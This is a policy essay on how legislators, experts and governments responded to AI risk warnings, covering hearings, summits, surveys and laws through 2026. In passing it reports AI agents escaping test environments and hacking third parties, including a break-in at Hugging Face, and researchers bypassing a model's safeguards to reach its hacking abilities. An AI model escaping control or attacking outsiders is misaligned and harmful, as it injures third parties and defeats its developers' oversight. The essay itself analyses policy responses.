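Policy researchers have also studied habituation. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* connects "narrative numbing" with the flood of information, misinformation and political polarization that came with the pandemic.

The events of 2026 count against the strongest version of the habituation argument. If people simply got used to warnings, Coxon's should have drawn fewer views than Leike's, but it drew about 28 times as many. Sharma's had drawn fewer than Leike's, which fits the argument, although the two counts may not cover the same length of time. The break-in also became news after several years of reports about AI systems misbehaving in tests. Unlike those incidents, it happened outside the laboratory, to a company that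 had not agreed to take part. People may get used to one kind of incident and still react when a worse kind occurs.

Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that attention doesn't guarantee action is better supported. OpenAI had taken steps to pause training, but on 28 August, days after publishing its report on the break-in, it began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

Their practical advice is close to what Kingdon and Birkland would give. They cite the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example of a shock helping people who already had a plan. Some US officials already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq, and the attacks gave them an excuse to do it, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks. Birkland adds that windows for policy change close quickly, and that opponents try to slow the debate until the alarm has passed and people are discussing costs.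 People who want limits on AI therefore need to draft them and find allies in government before the next incident.

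## What do political leaders and experts pay attention to?

Legislators and ministers rarely answer opinion polls, so researchers mostly infer their attention from what they do in public. Researchers count hearings, speeches and bills, and read party platforms and the declarations that governments sign at summits. A hearing suggests attention because committee time is scarce, but its title seldom shows which dangers the members discussed. Bills are a weaker signal, since a legislator can introduce one with no hope of passing it. In a platform, a party has to choose what to promise. In 2024 Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, while the Republicans promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI.

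Word counts of speeches depend on many small decisions, so they are less objective than they look. *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis*, a University of Helsinki study of how British MPs talk about AI, describes decisions about how to sample the debates, which words to ignore and where to set cut-offs. Some of the study's techniques turned out to be fairly useless.

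### Congress

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts 5 witnesses who testified at AI hearings in the US Congress in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. By this measure, Congress's attention jumped in the year after ChatGPT's release and had fallen by only about a fifth two years later, although talk of extinction had largely faded from the news. Mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries also rose, from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025).

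The witness counts are a weaker guide to which risks Congress cares about. Between 2017 and 2025, 113 witnesses spoke about AI governance in general and 74 about national security and defence. In the House of Representatives, 36 spoke about finance and economic policy, 18 about privacy and legal questions, and 15 about education and the workforce. These categories don't separate job losses from other economic matters, and none is specifically about pathogens or loss of control.

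The mix of witnesses has also changed. Companies supplied 13 percent in the 2017–18 Congress and 37 percent in the Congress that began in 2025, while the share from universities fell from 26 to 15 percent. Members now hear more from the people who build AI, a group that includes some of the most outspoken people on extinction risk and people with a commercial reason to oppose regulation.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses six hearings on the oversight of AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Three were about rules and legislation in general, and the others were about journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. At the opening hearing, in May 2023, the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out an old remark by Sam Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.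 Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs.

By January 2026, *What Washington Says About AGI*, a review of Congress, listed Blumenthal among the members who took the larger danger seriously. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) A LessWrong writer had one AI model search for every member's public statements on AI and another score them. The search found no substantial statement on AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Only about 20 seemed to take AGI seriously, and of the 21 named in the post, seven worried mainly or only about losing a race to China. The writer warns that the scores are noisy, and members may know more than they say in public, but no other review covers Congress as fully on this question.

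Don Beyer, a Democrat who was studying for a master's degree in machine learning at 75, was among the more worried lawmakers. He argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too much to ignore. Republicans could be alarmed too. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Dusty Johnson, a Republican from South Dakota, telling a House hearing that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many of the committee's members.

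The hacking incidents of 2026 gave Congress something more concrete to discuss. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked the Speaker for hearings and complained that Anthropic had taken months to detect three cases in which its models left a test environment and hacked third parties. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that members of both parties floated proposals because they feared developers were losing control of their models. In September, according to Axios, Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted to ban superintelligence, arranged a briefing for fellow senators on what he called AI's "extraordinary dangers".

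### The British Parliament

British parliamentarians discussed extinction repeatedly in the months before these incidents. On 10 December 2025, the independent MP Iqbal Mohamed opened a debate on AI safety (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Four weeks later, in a House of Lords debate, the Conservative Lord Fairfax asked the government to protect humanity from the risks of superintelligence, "including extinction" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He feared there might be only five years to do it. Parliamentarians raised the subject again in questions to ministers in January, February and May.

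Most of this committed the government to very little. MPs held the December debate in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where they cannot vote on the subject. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill against superintelligence, drafted by ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on extinction risk. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, says private members' bills very rarely become law.

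Ministers acknowledged the issue but did not share the alarm. When the Labour peer Luciana Berger asked on 3 February when superintelligence might arrive, Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security. He also pointed to the work of the AI Security Institute (Parallel Parliament, 2026). That July, Berger said in Fortune (2026) that companies were racing towards something they admitted could be an existential threat.

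### State and local officials

American state governments have paid more attention to AI's benefits than to its dangers. When Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) did their research for *Regulating AI*, 31 states had set up AI committees and 18 of those had published reports. The researchers scored how fully each report discussed benefits and risks in nine areas, such as health and education, and found that the reports discussed the benefits more fully. No report mentioned any risks in agriculture.

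They also compared the reports with the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks that its compilers drew from 65 documents, mostly academic.

| Risk | State reports | Research documents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 61% | 70% |
| Misinformation | 44% | 46% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 13% | 57% |
| AI pursuing its own goals or in conflict with human ones | 0% | 48% |

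The percentages for the states come from only 18 reports, so 13 percent is two or three of them. The comparison is also a little unfair, because the repository includes only documents written to classify risks, while a state committee may mainly want to know how to attract employers. The reports also all date from 2025 or earlier. Even so, the officials covered discrimination and misinformation about as often as researchers did, so a lack of interest in risk is unlikely to explain their silence on loss of control.

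Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed American local officials about AI in 2022 and 2023. The officials expected it to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarization, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it. Most supported government oversight. Support among Republican officials rose from a minority to a majority between the two surveys, which suggests that ChatGPT's release affected local politicians as well as Congress.

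### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

International AI summits show what governments are willing to endorse jointly. Britain started the series in 2023, and the summits' name has changed with each host.

| Summit | Date | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | November 2023 | Dangers of the most advanced models |
| AI Seoul Summit | May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
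| AI Action Summit, Paris | February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | February 2026 | People, planet and progress |

At Bletchley Park, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They mentioned hacking, biotechnology and problems of control, but not extinction. The Seoul summit covered innovation as well as safety, but 16 companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks, and governments pledged to set up more AI safety institutes.

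The shift away from AI safety was clearest at the Paris summit, where Vice President JD Vance told the other delegates, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," and said he had come to talk about opportunity. About 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vance warned against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the text did not deal adequately with national security. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the United States also dropped "safety" from the name of its institute.

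At the New Delhi summit, the Indian hosts focused on who would benefit from AI and made "safe and trusted AI" one of seven themes. Around 90 countries and organizations endorsed the final declaration. Many of them had not been at Bletchley Park, and a government whose citizens have little access to advanced AI has good reason to put access first. So some of the shift came from having more participants rather than from leaders changing their minds. Work on safety also continued, and Bengio's *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at Bletchley Park, came out shortly before both the Paris and New Delhi summits.

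No summit has met since the AI agents' attacks became public, so the events of 2026 have not yet reversed the change. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027. European officials had already begun calling for global rules the week Coxon resigned, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*.

### From laughter to speeches

At a White House briefing on 30 March 2023, Fox News reporter Peter Doocy relayed a warning from an expert, Yudkowsky, that everyone on Earth would die unless AI development stopped. Doocy asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether she agreed that this did not sound good. She and others in the room laughed.

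On 13 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI in her annual speech to the European Parliament. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) treat the speech as evidence that stories of catastrophe were already shaping policy, which they regret. In October the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, though he added that people need not lose sleep over it. The idea that AI could threaten humanity had become respectable because well-known scientists and company leaders had endorsed it that spring.

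Donald Trump's remarks in autumn 2026 changed almost weekly. On 10 September, two days after Coxon resigned, a reporter asked whether he worried that AI could cause human extinction, and he said he had no concerns. He worried instead about losing to China, which he thought was about a year behind, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *ترمب* (2026). On 14 September he called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, as The New Daily's *Trump* (2026) reports. A week later he was still mocking people who predicted doom and promising to press ahead with superintelligence, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

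Trump then softened his position. After meeting AI executives on 29 September, he called for "tremendous self-regulation", which Raw Story's *Trump baffles with 'tremendous' claim after existential warning about AI* (2026) presents as a puzzling response to warnings of catastrophe. By mid-October he accepted that AI needed some oversight, according to Kommersant's *Трамп согласился с необходимостью «присмотра» за ИИ* (2026). In June he had already signed an order that set up voluntary testing of the most advanced models, as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* notes, so the September posts did not represent his government's whole position.

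The most striking statement in China was an essay on global AI governance published in November by *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. It warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. The essay carries less weight than a speech by Xi Jinping would, and *Qiushi* prints many essays that never become policy. But its editors are unlikely to have published this one if the leadership thought the subject was ridiculous. Trump dismissed the risk on the grounds that America has to beat China, so it matters that a Chinese party journal was describing the same danger.

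### What AI researchers worry about

Politicians often defer to experts, but surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict each other. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 of them for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5 percent. Depending on the question's wording, 38 to 51 percent of respondents put it at 10 percent or more. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 78 percent of 111 AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

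O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, got a very different impression by asking an open question. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers to take part, and analysed 4,260 responses. Only 3.4 percent of those who answered named existential risk as the one thing that most worried them about AI. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1).

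The two kinds of result are compatible. Suppose 100 researchers all believe AI has a 5 percent chance of wiping out humanity and a 95 percent chance of being used by criminals for fraud. All 100 might agree that the field should be concerned about extinction and still name fraud as their main worry.

The 3.4 percent for existential risk also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0), unspecified safety fears (1.6) and human disempowerment (1.0). Together with existential risk, these make up 12 percent of answers, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one category. That would top the list, but the four categories about harmful or careless use can be combined too, and they cover nearly 25 percent. Either way, most researchers were more worried about how people would use AI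 than about what AI would do by itself.

Neither survey shows conclusively what researchers think today. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that the design of Grace's survey favoured alarming answers, and O'Donovan and colleagues object that an organization with an interest in existential risk ran it and asked people to forecast something nobody can know. Their own survey had a response rate of 7.6 percent, and 77 percent of respondents worked in universities or research organizations, so it is weak evidence of what staff at the leading companies think. It also took place before the first "reasoning" models, as Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) points out, and two years before AI agents began breaking out of tests.

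### Experts, company staff and the public

Experts are much more hopeful about AI than other people, though they share some of the public's worries. Pew surveyed 1,013 American AI experts and 5,410 other adults in 2024 and published the comparison in April 2025. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their researchers' answers with those from a 2023 British government survey of the public. Anthropic asked its staff and American adults the same questions in August 2026 and published the results in October.

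| View | Survey | Experts or staff | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the US over 20 years | Pew | 56% | 17% |
| AI will mean fewer jobs in the US | Pew | 39% | 64% |
| Regulation will probably not go far enough | Pew | 56% | 58% |
| AI's benefits match or outweigh its risks | O'Donovan and colleagues | 87% | 57% |
| AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | Anthropic | 91% | 39% |

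Experts and the public differ most on AI's benefits and the speed of progress. Researchers and the British public chose the same top three harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Experts and the public were also almost equally likely to want stricter regulation, so an expert can be enthusiastic about AI and still want a government to restrain it. Luye Bao and colleagues, whose survey O'Donovan's paper summarizes, found that 41 percent of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21 percent of the public.

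Anthropic's result is about what people expect AI to be able to do, so it doesn't show that the staff are more frightened. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. But their different expectations for the future may explain much of the difference in alarm. Someone who thinks machines will soon outdo the best scientists has more reason to take seriously the question of who will control them than someone who expects a better chatbot. O'Donovan and colleagues found a similar pattern among researchers. Few named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, but the share was 5 percent among those who thought AGI inevitable and 1 percent among those who did not.

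Researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI, so working in the industry does not by itself make people anxious. The alarm that made news in 2026 came from a few frontier companies, whose employees see unreleased models and have also often read the arguments about extinction. Surveys cannot yet separate the effects of the two.

### Do leaders worry more than they admit?

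Some politicians seem to take the danger more seriously than their speeches imply. Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about safety, but three months later he told the New York Times that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves itself and escapes control. He doubted that America could pause, because China might not. Trump told Fox Business in February 2024, before returning to office, that AI was maybe the most dangerous thing out there. Bruce Westerman, a Republican congressman from Arkansas, has said that humankind might have been better off never discovering AI, but that the race is on regardless.

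These public remarks show that a leader may dismiss a risk in one setting because admitting it would support a policy he opposes, though they can't prove what anyone thinks in private. Vance and Westerman both accept part of the warning but reject slowing down, for the same reason. People like them have noticed the risk, so inattention is not the obstacle. Politicians can also exaggerate risks, since a speech about the end of humanity gets more coverage than one about audit standards.

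### The case for looking elsewhere

Some people have considered the risk of extinction and decided that other harms should come first. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) sets out this view and welcomes the move away from existential risk at the Paris summit. The essay accepts that a superintelligent system with badly specified goals would be extremely dangerous and that developers do not know how to prevent this. But it argues that such systems are remote, because making models bigger is bringing smaller gains and 76 percent of 475 researchers in one survey doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce general intelligence. It also finds "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents are close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary human technician. It concludes that governments, which have limited money and expertise, should deal with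 present harms first and take up the larger problem later.

This is a reasoned ranking, and it would be unfair to say that people who hold it are ignoring the risk. It probably describes many of the researchers who put misuse or misinformation first, but it is less convincing as a description of everyone else. Only 21 percent of the experts in Field's survey had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the argument that an AI system with almost any goal would have reasons to protect itself and gather resources. Those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned, though this does not show that learning about the subject causes concern, since people who are already worried are more likely to study it. The 18 state reports did not discuss loss of control, even to argue that it was too remote to matter.

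Brookings's ranking also depended on there being plenty of time. By June 2026 Anthropic was calling for the option of a pause because AI might begin to improve itself, and the same possibility led employees to sign *Pacing the Frontier* the next month. A government could still decide that fraud or unemployment deserves more effort, but it can no longer rely on the 2025 argument that AI agents are nowhere near doing research.

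## How far has policy answered the warnings, risk by risk?

Laws are a better measure of how far governments have answered the warnings than speeches and summit declarations, which are not binding. For each risk, the response gap is the time between the first prominent warning and the first binding rule. At first, we count only rules that were written with AI in mind and are still in force. Older laws on war, crime, work and privacy also cover some of these risks, and including them makes some of the gaps much shorter.

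### Weapons

Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in November 2012. Governments began discussing these weapons in Geneva in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block a decision. In 2019 the members endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles.

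Supporters of a treaty also went to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. According to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, 152 states voted for a resolution on these weapons in 2023 and 166 in 2024. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records a vote of 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions but against the 2025 one. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* puts the latest count, from autumn 2026, at 163. But such resolutions are only recommendations. Another, demanding human control over AI in nuclear command systems, passed by 118 votes to 9, and the UN lists the United States, Russia, Britain and France among those opposed.

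In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding agreement on AI weapons by 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, 2023). The last real chance to start on one was the CCW's review conference in November 2026. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, published on a site run by a group that wants a treaty, Løvold (2026) reports that a clear majority at first backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The United States and Russia then weakened the text. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, it still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone.

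The UN arms conference gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft a text on autonomous weapons. States will decide afterwards whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The article also cites a count by campaigners of 98 states that support binding rules or are open to them. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward". Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the ambassador of Brazil, which had joined six other countries in proposing negotiations, as telling reporters that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". The ambassador has the better case, because talks have gone on for twelve years and any member can still veto a treaty in 2028.

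National policies fill little of the gap. A Pentagon directive of 2012, revised in 2023, requires that autonomous weapons let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each strike, and the department can change it without Congress's approval. Britain said in 2022 that it would not build weapons without "context-appropriate human involvement", but this is also a policy rather than a law. China told the CCW in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them, and defined them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. The European Union's AI Act, the broadest AI law, exempts military uses.

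### Pathogens

Someone who gets a recipe for a pathogen from a chatbot still has to make the pathogen, and one way is to order the DNA from a company that builds strands to a customer's specification. Companies can screen orders by comparing each one with a database of dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. Biosecurity researchers regard screening as one of the best defences against AI-assisted attacks because it works however the attacker got the idea.

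Screening of synthetic DNA orders is voluntary in most of the world. Many large suppliers have screened orders since 2009 under an industry agreement. The US government published guidance in 2010, and in 2024 the White House went further and told researchers with federal grants to buy only from companies that screen. Private buyers could still use companies that did not. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the 2024 framework within 90 days, but the new version was still overdue at the end of the year. Members of Congress have proposed compulsory screening since at least 2023. Britain also issued voluntary guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed a legal duty to screen in December 2025, as part of a Biotech Act that needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

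Two experiments suggest that a law would help against DNA suppliers that don't check orders properly, but that it would also have to require regular updates to screening software. In 2023, with the FBI's approval, researchers at MIT ordered disguised DNA fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, a team led by Microsoft used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar, and screening software missed many of them. After its makers updated the software, it caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work.

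AI models are under stricter rules. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risk that people will use them to make biological weapons. The requirement took effect about three years after researchers began to connect AI with biological and chemical weapons, the shortest gap for any of these dangers. But the Act leaves DNA suppliers mostly to police themselves, even though DNA is easier to control than knowledge.

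### Jobs

Congress once acted on the fear of automation. The Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962, passed 13 years after Wiener wrote to Reuther, funded retraining for workers who had lost their jobs to machines. In 1966 President Johnson's commission recommended further measures, including a guaranteed minimum income and public jobs for people who could find no other work. President Nixon's version of a minimum income passed the House in 1970 but failed in the Senate. In 1973 Congress replaced the 1962 act with a general training programme.

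Very little of today's law deals with AI and unemployment. A 1988 law usually requires American employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but they don't have to say why. In March 2025 New York added a question to its notice form asking whether automation was a cause. Bloomberg reported about a year later that none of the companies that had filed, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had said yes. In November 2025 senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make large companies report AI-related layoffs every quarter, but Congress hasn't passed it.

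Plans to replace lost income are further off. Federal aid for workers displaced by foreign trade never covered automation, and it stopped accepting new applicants in 2022. No country has adopted a basic income in response to AI. In 2017 South Korea reduced a tax break for companies that invested in automation, a change some newspapers called the first robot tax. The framework for AI legislation that Trump issued in March 2026 lists an "AI-ready workforce" among its aims, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), but this refers to training rather than income support.

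European law protects workers more from being managed by AI than from being replaced by it. A directive that member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026 bars delivery and taxi platforms from dismissing a worker by algorithm alone.

Doing little about mass unemployment is easier to defend than doing little about the other dangers, because forecasts of it have failed so often. The lack of data is harder to defend, because a reporting duty would cost companies little and researchers would no longer have to infer AI's effect on hiring from a departure from the pre-pandemic trend.

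### Surveillance

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police from using facial recognition, 43 years after Weizenbaum warned about automated listening. Illinois had restricted the collection of face scans in 2008, but its law applied only to private companies. Other cities followed San Francisco, and some later relaxed their bans.

The European Union acted on a larger scale. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned several uses outright:

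- "social scoring", in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and then treats them badly in unrelated matters
- building facial recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
- inferring people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons
- predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from a personality profile
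- live facial recognition by police in public places

Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The last ban, on live recognition, has wide exceptions. Police may use live recognition to look for missing people, prevent a terrorist attack or find suspects in serious crimes, normally with permission from a judge or an independent authority. They may also use the same software on recorded footage, under looser rules. The Act does not cover national security, including intelligence agencies' work in that area.

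The United States has no federal law on AI surveillance. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that under the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, police generally need a warrant for a person's mobile phone location records. But government agencies can buy similar data from commercial brokers without a warrant. The House passed a bill to stop this in April 2024, by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. Some protection has come from lawsuits. In 2024, Detroit's police agreed not to arrest anyone based on facial recognition alone, as part of a settlement with Robert Williams over his wrongful arrest.

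Loose laws of this kind were behind Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The company had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 but wanted to rule out domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use its Claude models for all lawful purposes, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. This meant accepting the limits that Congress and the courts had set, which Anthropic thought were not enough. Talks failed, and in February 2026 the government designated the company a supply chain risk.

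The Pentagon used two separate legal powers to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that in August a judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it doing national security work. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems while Anthropic considers a further challenge.

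The courts in both cases decided how far the government can go against a supplier that refuses to help, not whether mass surveillance or autonomous weapons should be legal. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight other leading AI companies to use their models on classified networks, so one company's refusal could not restrict these uses as a law would.

### Extinction and loss of control

Since 2023, most new law on the most powerful AI models has treated hacking, pathogens and loss of control together. An early example, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, required developers to tell the government when they trained a model above a certain size and to share their safety test results. President Trump revoked it on the day he returned to office.

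California's legislature passed a stronger measure, SB 1047, in August 2024. The bill would have required a safety plan and a way to shut down the model for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and it would have let the state sue developers whose models caused a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law covering only the largest models could give people a false sense of security.

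Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for catastrophic risks and follow it. They must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and may not punish employees who report dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage, including risks from models that escape their developer's control. But each company decides what level of risk is acceptable. Developers have to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face would not have counted on that ground, though a separate clause on models that deceive their developers might have applied.

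New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat offences. It takes effect in January 2027.

The EU has the strongest powers. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. An official code of practice lists loss of control among the risks they should consider. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later, on 2 August 2026. It can now inspect models, keep them off the European market, and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties apply to models that companies put on the market, and it is less clear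 whether they cover a model that escapes during testing, before anyone outside the company can use it.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, includes safety duties for very large models, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. Since August 2023, China has required a security assessment before companies offer many generative AI services to the public, but mainly to control the content they produce. In November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering AI systems' whole life cycle, according to the Chinese outlet ifeng.

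### Washington's voluntary rules

The US government has relied on agreements with companies, backed by some pressure. Under the order Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers can give officials up to 30 days to examine a model before release. The plan closely resembles the Biden requirement he had revoked, except that it is voluntary (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). According to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), the White House decided in August not to publish the framework for these reviews. Outsiders therefore can't tell what a model has to do to pass.

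Ten days after the order, officials showed that they could also compel a company to act. Researchers had reportedly found a way to bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's new Fable 5 model and use its full hacking abilities. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreigner could use Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5, and gave it 90 minutes to comply, according to *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer. The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. The company couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department allowed selected organizations to use them again on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later.

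Six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) signed a safety accord with the White House in September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the accord contained no dates until December. Each company has now agreed to hire an outside auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

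A coalition that includes Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the conservative Institute for Family Studies had already told the Senate that promises like these would not be enough. Its letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asked Congress to make safety standards and independent audits mandatory and to leave stronger state laws in place.

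### What Congress has proposed

None of Congress's bills to regulate powerful models has become law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

For much of that time, members were discussing whether to weaken the rules that existed. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, who wrote the draft, introduced the FRONTIER Act with several colleagues in July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the act combined outside audits and incident reports with uniform national standards, to avoid a patchwork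 of state rules. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping a dangerous release even harder than it already was.

By December the proposals were much tougher. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

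| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Sen. Schiff | Rep. Trahan |
| Who tests models | Government staff inside the companies | Independent organizations | Independent organizations |
| Main requirement | Meet government safety standards | Get approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one that directly addresses self-improving AI systems. The regulator could limit how quickly a company's models become more capable and require a minimum of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The bill would also make developers liable when their models harm outsiders in ways nobody intended. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would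 take effect 18 months after the bill passed.

It also has only one Republican supporter, Celeste Maloy. Obernolte is not formally backing Trahan's revised bill. Hashim and colleagues are right that politicians have moved from vague concern to drafting laws that would have practical effects, but a bill does not address the warnings until it passes.

### Investigators and courts

In the meantime, officials have turned to their existing powers. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards, and Axios reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate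 safeguards.

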